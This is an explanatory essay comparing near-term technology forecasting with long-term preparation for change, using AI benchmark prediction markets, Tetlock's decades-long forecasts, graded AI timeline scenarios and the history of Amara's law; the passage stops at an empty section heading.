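# Near-term forecasting and long-horizon preparation for technological change

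## Forecasting and preparing as two uses of effort

Technological forecasting means predicting which technologies will appear, when, and with what effects. Preparing for technological change means building skills, equipment, rules or institutions now so that people cope better with later changes. Both draw on the same limited money and expert attention. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case because it changes fast enough to make a new prediction worthwhile every week and may also alter working life over decades.

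People already trade on which company's AI model will lead a benchmark (a standard set of tasks on which researchers score models) next quarter. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the online exchange Kalshi offered a contract on which company would be first on LiveBench's coding list at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on 31 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was ahead with 85.99 points. Traders bid close to 60 cents for the Anthropic contract, which pays a dollar if Anthropic wins, so they put its chances at about 60%. An eight-member expert panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. The two forecasts differed widely, but the list on 31 December, four months later, will show which company won.

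An education ministry might want to rebuild vocational training because the work of electricians, bookkeepers and machine operators may change over the next fifteen years. If it needs two years to agree new standards, one to retrain instructors and buy equipment, and three to teach the first class, the first graduates will start work after six years. The officials do not know which tasks machines will take over, or when, and no result will be published on a fixed date to show whether they chose well. They still have to decide, because the old courses keep turning out graduates in the meantime.

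### The basic terms

A forecast is a statement about a future event that someone can later check, ideally with a probability and a date attached. Making a statement checkable takes more work than it seems. The rules for *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Polymarket, specify which public leaderboard settles the bet and what happens if the leaderboard is offline. They settle any tie that remains after the other tiebreakers by the alphabetical order of company names, so Google would beat xAI. "AI will transform the economy" is not a forecast, however likely it sounds, because it doesn't specify how or when anyone could check it.

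Preparation is action taken now so that a later change does less harm or more good. Foresight, which lies between forecasting and preparation, is the organised study of several possible futures, usually without probabilities. A foresight team at an education ministry might describe one future in which machines do most bookkeeping and another in which bookkeepers supervise the machines, then ask which courses would be useful in both. People who do this work are often called futurists.

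The near term runs to about two years ahead, the medium term from about two to ten, and the long horizon beyond ten. Writers on AI often draw the lines elsewhere. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute listed six ways to separate the near term from the long term: calendar date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He defined near-term AI as AI that exists or that developers have a clear path to building, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. A human-level system that arrived next year would therefore still count as long-term AI. He also used "futurist" for anyone who favours attention to long-term AI, a different group from the people who run foresight exercises.

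Lead time is the time from the start of a preparation until it works, six years in the ministry's case. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a smaller example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He estimated that a book takes about five years to have real impact, counting planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication, and a year or more for readers to take it up.

Ord's subject was AI timelines. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Ord was most concerned with transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, though authors set different thresholds. He set his at the point where AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or had doubled the global rate of technological progress. His median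 date was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years ahead, so giving only the median would leave out most of what he believes.

### What makes a forecast worth having

Murphy (1993), writing about weather forecasting in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster really believes (consistency), match what then happens (quality), or benefit people who use it to make decisions (value). He held that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing what their users decide. A perfect prediction of next quarter's benchmark leader therefore has no value to a person who would do the same thing whichever company won.

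Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the simplest version of this idea as arithmetic. A user stands to lose an amount L if a bad event happens and can avoid the loss by paying C beforehand. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is pL, so the user should pay whenever pL is greater than C, or equivalently whenever p is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the user should pay at any probability above 10%.

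Suppose, with invented figures, that the ministry's new curriculum costs 20 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million if the work changes as officials fear. Building it is worthwhile at any probability above 20%. Even an excellent forecast that raises the estimate from 40% to 70% doesn't help officials decide, because they would build the curriculum at either number. A forecast that correctly lowers the estimate from 30% to 10% would lead them to skip the curriculum, saving 20 million while accepting an expected loss of 10 million. Extra forecasting therefore matters least for cheap precautions against large losses, unless it could lower the probability to the threshold.

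The same arithmetic explains why a probability is more useful than a best guess. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of heavy rain over Europe in the summer of 2014, using long-run rainfall frequencies as the baseline. The probability forecasts had more economic value than the single best guess for every ratio of cost to loss, and the single guess had no value for users whose ratio was very high or very low. They also reported Murphy's earlier result that a forecast's value, averaged over users with every ratio of cost to loss between 0 and 1, equals the Brier skill score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. A more accurate forecast by this measure is therefore more valuable on average across those users, though it may not be more valuable to a particular user.

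Weather forecasts are easier to value than most, however, because forecasters issue predictions every day and can add up the results after a season. The ministry will rebuild its curriculum only once and will never learn what would have happened if it had kept the old one. Even for weather, value is hard to calculate. Doswell and Brooks argued in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that accuracy and value interact in ways too complicated for theory to settle, so researchers have to measure value among actual users. Nobody should expect a table showing what long-range technology forecasts are worth. The threshold rule is still useful because it makes people say what they would do differently.

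### Umbrellas and rain dances

Preparing also requires knowledge of cause and effect, which no forecast supplies. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference with two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second needs only to predict how likely rain is, while the first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

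Their formal version is short. Call the policymaker's choice X₀, the outcome Y, and the payoff π, which depends on both. The effect on the payoff of a small change in the choice is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the choice with the outcome held fixed. Its size depends on Y, as an umbrella is useful only if it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the choice on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. For an umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero because umbrellas do not change the weather. A rain dance does not directly keep anyone dry, so its ∂π/∂X₀ is zero. In most real decisions neither term is zero, so a policymaker has to both predict the outcome and estimate how the choice affects it.

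Kleinberg and colleagues thought that economists had neglected umbrella problems, in which a decision depends on a prediction, and they studied one from American medicine. A hip or knee replacement is painful and takes months to recover from, so it does a patient little good if she dies within the year. Using insurance claims from before the operation, they fitted a statistical model to 65,395 older patients who had the surgery in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. Of the tenth that the model rated most at risk, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 4.2% of all the patients. In a simulation, giving those operations to other eligible patients averted 10,512 futile procedures a year nationally and redirected $158 million, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The prediction helps people by changing a decision, but it looks only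 one year ahead and draws on tens of thousands of similar cases. Forecasters of AI have no comparable data.

The benchmark bet is almost purely an umbrella problem, because buying a contract does not affect the leaderboard and the trader needs only a good probability. Vocational training is harder to classify. The ministry cannot do much about the pace of AI research, so in that respect it also faces an umbrella problem. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the payoff is known, as it is for an umbrella in the rain. Nobody knows as clearly whether a new course gets a displaced bookkeeper into a job, and finding out takes a causal study of training. The ministry may also influence the outcome a little, since employers may bring in new machines sooner where they can hire people who know how to run them. Even with a perfect forecast of the labour market in fifteen years, the ministry's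 officials would still have most of this work to do.

### Where the two activities overlap

Every preparation rests on some belief about the future, even one that seems to avoid prediction. A ministry that teaches general skills instead of guessing which trades will shrink is betting that those skills will keep their value longer than narrow ones. In a decision about a book, Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book with a five-year lead time has roughly a four in five chance of having its effect before transformative AI arrives.

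Forecasting can also be a step in preparing. Start-ups now sell AI-made forecasts, and according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of them, Mantic, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. The client can act on these before the rules arrive. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, though, and the co-founder of another firm, Preseen, used AI tools to help turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. His forecasts clearly had value in Murphy's sense, because they changed his bets and made him rich, but they left everyone else about as prepared for the future as before.

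Sometimes a modest forecast makes a more ambitious one unnecessary. Suppose a software firm has to choose an AI coding tool. It could try to predict which model will lead next quarter, or it could look at how long leaders last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured this on its composite index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that from February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A firm that expects this turnover to continue will avoid long contracts and keep its tools easy to swap. Its plan depends on the lead changing again, which is much safer to predict than who will take it.

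Forecasting and preparation overlap, but they still compete for time. An analyst who spends a week on leaderboards cannot spend that week designing courses. Ord argues in Forethought's essay that people who take later arrival dates seriously should spend less time on daily AI news and on who is ahead.

### Four kinds of thing that people predict

People predict capabilities (what a system can do in a test), product releases (what a company puts on sale and when), adoption (who uses it and for what), and social effects such as changes in wages, employment or law. Much confusion about technology forecasts comes from treating these as the same thing. They change at different speeds, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

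AI capability has recently risen quickly and fairly smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without that training gained 6 points a year.

New AI models come in bursts. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Google each released a new model between 23 and 28 October 2026, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came only two weeks after its previous top model. These releases soon affected the rankings on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' blind votes. In the week of 12 to 18 October, Gemini 4 Argon led the general list and Claude Opus 5.5 led the list for front-end programming, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026).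 Six weeks later, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on the general list and Claude Fable 5.2 first for front-end programming. Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 2 points, well within the margin of error.

Next quarter's benchmark leader depends largely on release dates and on which list one reads, and less on capability than it may seem. The Kalshi panel shared this view. Seven of its eight members thought the missing model most likely to upset the market by the end of the year was a coding model in OpenAI's latest series.

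Adoption can lag far behind invention. The spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions is called diffusion, and old equipment slows it down. Baum cites a 2016 report that some American nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s, and he notes that the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, is due to fly through the 2050s. Armed forces are an extreme case, and a phone app can reach millions of users within days, but hospitals and schools adopt technology at a pace closer to that of armed forces.

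Social effects depend on adoption and on how people respond to it, so their timing is usually the hardest to predict. They are also what the education ministry cares about. Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Because the law is about effects, a steady trend in capabilities does not refute it.

AI timelines also mix forecasts of capability with forecasts of adoption. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo is forecasting a capability, while Erdil's event cannot happen until employers have handed the work over, so adoption may account for some, but not all, of the fifteen-year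 gap. Their medians were also far apart in 2023, when both forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

How far ahead can forecasters predict, and how far ahead do they, the public and governments actually look? What can people usefully do about a change when they don't know when it will come, and how should they divide their effort between the chances that it comes early or late? Does forecasting the next quarter, or rebuilding training over fifteen years, deserve more of that effort than it gets now?

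## How far ahead technology forecasts stay accurate

To learn how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead, researchers need a fair way to score forecasts and a supply of old forecasts whose dates have passed. They have a good scoring method, but old forecasts that anyone can score are scarce. The most useful set comes from the study of world politics.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

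A forecaster can get a low Brier score, which normally indicates accuracy, without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a forecaster has to say how likely each of 100 countries is to test a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, and two of them do. Answering 0% every time earns 98 scores of 0 and two scores of 1, an average of 0.02. A fairer test is to compare the forecaster with someone who always gives the base rate, the share of such events that happen. If the base rate is b, that person scores (1 − b)² on a share b of the questions and b² on the rest, for an average of b(1 − b). Here b is 0.02, so the average is also about 0.02, and the forecaster who answered 0% showed no skill. The Brier skill score, which Murphy linked to a forecast's economic value, is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a baseline score like this one.

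Researchers also split the Brier score into parts, because two people can earn the same score for different reasons:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and depends only on the events. Resolution is how well the forecaster tells the events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

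### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that certain changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years he asked which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

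Nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gives a long-range forecaster a chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The baseline in the table is a forecaster who always gives the share that did change as the probability. Nobody could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so beating the baseline is harder than it looks.

| Topic | Years ahead | Share that changed | Baseline's Brier score | Specialists | Other forecasters |
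|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists were people who had made the topic a large part of their careers or had written about it. Across all three time horizons, the nuclear specialists' average score was 0.034 and the other forecasters' was 0.057. Both groups had almost no calibration error, so nearly all of the gap came from resolution. In 25-year forecasts, specialists gave the countries that did become declared nuclear powers an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from the others. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

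Forecast error grew by about 0.002 for each additional year ahead on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. Some of this growth doesn't reflect fading skill, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, and the baseline's error rises too. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at ten years but only about a tenth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was two-thirds lower than the baseline's at ten years and still only half the baseline's at 25. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded scores, but skill clearly faded faster on borders.

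Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible reason for the difference is the state of the underlying science. The requirements for building a nuclear bomb are well understood, while political science has few comparably firm principles for predicting when a border will move. The researchers also fitted a curve to the forecasting error and extended it. On that curve, from shortly after 50 years, border forecasters do no better than someone who answers 50% to every question, while nuclear specialists still do better than that at 100 years. The curve is little more than a guess, because it was fitted to only three forecast distances.

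The study has serious weaknesses, and its authors list most of them. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 were nuclear specialists, and the 1997 group had 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They chose from eleven probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and were told to round down if the risk felt closer to zero than to 10%. This hid any difference between estimates of 4% and 0.1%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The nuclear result also rests on only India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the last two count twice because they were on the list in both years. Tetlock and colleagues concede that any long-range success came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

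In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, because the specialists would have scored 0.85 on the nuclear war questions and the others 0.73, where lower is better. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event with stated probability f happens. If a war broke out, someone who had put 1% on it would get a Brier score of 0.98 and someone who had put 10% on it would get 0.81, so the two look almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.3.

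### How a small yearly risk adds up

Long-range questions usually ask whether something will happen by a given date, so the answer depends on how risk accumulates. If an event has the same chance f every year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen within T years is (1 − f)^T. A 1% chance each year therefore comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. If education ministry officials thought there was a 5% chance each year that machines would take over most bookkeeping, they should put the chance over fifteen years at 54%, even though the change is unlikely in any one year.

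Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters reasoned this way. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. The forecasters' answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition, but most people who started at 10% or more raised their later answers too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

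The formula depends on the risk staying constant. In the first five years, 10% of the listed borders changed. At that rate, 41% would have changed within 25 years, but only 23% did. Tetlock and colleagues thought a constant rate was reasonable for the period, but their border counts fit it badly, perhaps because they had picked places already in dispute and the most explosive disputes led to changes early. The forecasters, who had raised their answers cautiously, were only about three points too low on average at 25 years.

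### Marking old technology forecasts

Many long-range forecasts by technologists survive from the 1960s and 1970s. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead, so Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed what he could find. He learned little, and gave seven reasons why.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. Someone forecast in 1964 that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess program would count. Others are precise but can't be checked for lack of data. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but researchers who tried to check this found population figures only for other years. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so someone who was right half the time could have been 50%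 or 90% confident. Hardly anyone recorded what a simple poll or trend line would have predicted at the time, so it is hard to tell how difficult the questions were. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to be careful. Where one method beat another, nobody had run an experiment that could show why. Even a good record might not transfer to a grantmaker's own forecasts, which cover other subjects and use other methods.

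Muehlhauser also commissioned Mullins (2018), a study of long-range forecasts, from the researchers behind Fye and colleagues (2013), which had scored a large collection of old technology forecasts. The researchers took statements from old documents and judged whether each had come true. They compared the results with a model of random guessing that Muehlhauser did not find convincing, and he found the follow-up hard to learn from too. The success rate in such a collection depends heavily on which statements people chose to make. Twenty-year forecasts could easily have a higher success rate than five-year forecasts if they covered safer subjects.

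In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% were.

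Kahn and Wiener apparently expected 90 to 95% of their 100 innovations to come true. Muehlhauser supports this reading with the book's shorter list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one in favour, a probability of 83%, so they must have considered the main list more likely still. If they had given each of the 100 a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. However, the book disclaims any attempt to predict the future, and several items are vague enough that Albright's experts disagreed widely about them.

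The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Engineers already had early versions of these in 1967. The four worst-rated were cheap missile defence, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and two forecasts of human hibernation, one for days and one for months. Nuclear explosives also existed in 1967, so a working device was evidently not enough if people did not want to use it that way. All 100 forecasts shared one deadline, so Albright's figure applies to forecasts 33 years ahead and can't show how accuracy fell over shorter periods.

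Forecast accuracy may hardly fall over a year or so. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, asked questions that mostly closed within six months. Its best forecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before, according to *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's article. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, also found that longer horizons did not hurt accuracy among Open Philanthropy's staff, who attach forecasts to the grants they recommend. But Open Philanthropy warned that staff typically scored their own predictions and that the scored predictions were not a representative sample. Staff also chose what to predict, so the longer-range questions may have been easier.

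### AI forecasts whose dates have passed

AI forecasters get results sooner, though most results so far cover only one to five years. The largest structured set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters, who had proven records in earlier tournaments, and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

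The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI test scores in school mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

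On climate technology, superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Because the errors ran in both directions, a general rule that technology always moves faster, or slower, than people think would not have corrected them all.

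Over about three years, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules.

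At one year, forecasters have done better on AI. In a survey that the group AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median answers with the results:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
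| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The one-year AI forecasts were more accurate than the three-year ones, but different people made them, so the difference may not be due to the time horizon. Most of the 421 survey respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to underestimate progress as the superforecasters of 2022 had.

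Confident predictions about a single dramatic achievement have fared worse, even at one year. *2025 in AI predictions* checks a long list of them. Aidan McLau had put a 60% chance on an OpenAI reasoning model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company's system would prove theorems as well as he could by the end of 2025, and it didn't. Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was rated "mostly false". It was harder to mark because AI systems were far better than people at some things and worse at others.

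### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence, far beyond any human ability, during 2027. Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though they knew each added detail made it less likely. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

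In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025. Across the quantities it compared, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, while the scenario had the front-runner three to nine months ahead.

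The 0.65 depends on how the team averaged the results. They took an average for each category, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then combined the categories. The mean and median of the individual predictions are higher, at 0.75 and 0.84, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which mostly kept pace. The team thinks computing power is a weaker guide to AI progress than this weight implies. That view is reasonable, but the same record could support a much higher grade, and a less sympathetic grader might have chosen other quantities to assess.

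If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates are based on eight or nine months of results and on the assumption that the scenario is right about its later steps, none of which can be checked yet.

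The forecasters have moved their own dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that studied the scenario in 2025, concluded that automated coding would take longer because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards that view during 2025, then moved their dates earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, with new methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up its users' work. Good forecasters should update on new evidence, so an outsider who treats one of these dates as fixed may have to replan within the year.

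*Situational Awareness*, a much-discussed 2024 essay, predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's eight main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, was clearly wrong. Two were still open and two were too early to grade, though the essay's best-known prediction was only about a year from its date.

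### Errors about capability and errors about effects

The one-year survey suggests that people predict AI's capabilities more accurately than its real-world effects. The worst of the five benchmark forecasts, on Cybench, was about a quarter below the result. The revenue forecast was almost half below the actual figure, and the forecast of public concern was three times too high. Part of this difference arises because a test score cannot go above 100%, while revenue can keep multiplying. Epoch AI also points out that forecasters don't have as much good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from, and suggests that better records would improve the forecasts.

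An older forecast by Kokotajlo shows a similar split over five years. His *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, sketched AI's near future year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged it remarkably accurate, though the blog's author had helped write AI 2027 and was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. A social effect he forecast, a surge in AI-made propaganda, seemed to follow easily from better language models but did not happen.

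Forecasters can also be right about the resources going into AI but wrong about how efficiently algorithms will use them. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built models that estimate when advanced AI will arrive based on how much computing power it might need. A retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed at a rate equivalent to 30% progress a year, and the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows about 4-fold at 30% a year and about 243-fold at 200%. Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. She had said this was the part of her model she was least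 sure of.

This kind of error grows with the length of the forecast, unlike the error in the nuclear forecasts. A forecaster who misjudges a steady growth rate will be slightly wrong after one year and very wrong after ten. Forecasts of social effects contain this error as well as errors about adoption.

### What stays predictable for ten years or more

Long-range forecasts work best for changes that are slow and have visible requirements. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs a programme, which outsiders can often detect years before a test. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions would capture most of what their nuclear specialists knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were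 close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

The education ministry can predict student numbers fifteen years ahead fairly well, because almost everyone who will start its courses then has already been born. It can also estimate how many of today's machine tools will still be in use by counting them and asking how long firms usually keep them. Both forecasts rely on things that already exist and change slowly. Predicting which tasks AI will perform well in fifteen years is harder, because that depends on a growth rate that even careful modellers got wrong by a wide margin within a few years.

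Forecasting whether something will happen within a long window is also easier than forecasting exactly when. A forecaster who expected North Korea's test in 2004 would have been wrong about the year but right that it would come by 2022. Many preparations only require getting the window right. A trained workforce, for example, is useful whether the change arrives in year eleven or fourteen.

Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of events is uneven, as with a sudden wave of border changes, and when the outcome could easily have gone the other way. Nobody seriously tries to name an American president 25 years ahead, for example. Sceptics would add that most questions people care about are like this, and that Tetlock's team succeeded only by choosing the exceptions. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose favourable questions. They propose a joint test in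 which each side picks questions that the other should find hard, and both say beforehand which results would change their minds.

So far, there is little reason to trust one forecaster over another on a single unprecedented event decades away. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later. When Tetlock asked about nuclear war within a century, his specialists gave an average probability of 40%, compared with 42% for the others, although the specialists had predicted more accurately than everyone else which countries would build nuclear weapons.

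## Why a technology's early effects are overestimated and its later ones underestimated

Past forecasts of AI's test scores were more accurate than forecasts of its revenue or its effect on public opinion. The best-known rule about errors in forecasting a technology's effects is Amara's law, which is that people overestimate them in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an American engineer who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. If the law were reliable, planners could discount promises about the next few years and prepare for more long-term change than most people expect. But the law includes no dates, and people usually defend it with stories about technologies that succeeded.

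### Where the law came from

Accounts differ on when Amara first said it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* gives 1978. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* says Amara told colleagues in the 1960s, and notes that people also credit a similar remark to Bill Gates. The forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, thinks the first instance is buried in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. His account appears in a footnote to Matt Ridley's newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*.

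The computer pioneer J. C. R. Licklider made a similar claim in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so others were already saying it. Licklider's maxim is easier to test than Amara's because it specifies the number of years, but it is about what people can achieve rather than a technology's effects. Saffo knew of vaguer versions from the early 1900s. He credits Amara with stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting, and remembers that Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable hearing it called his law.

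### Friction and accumulation

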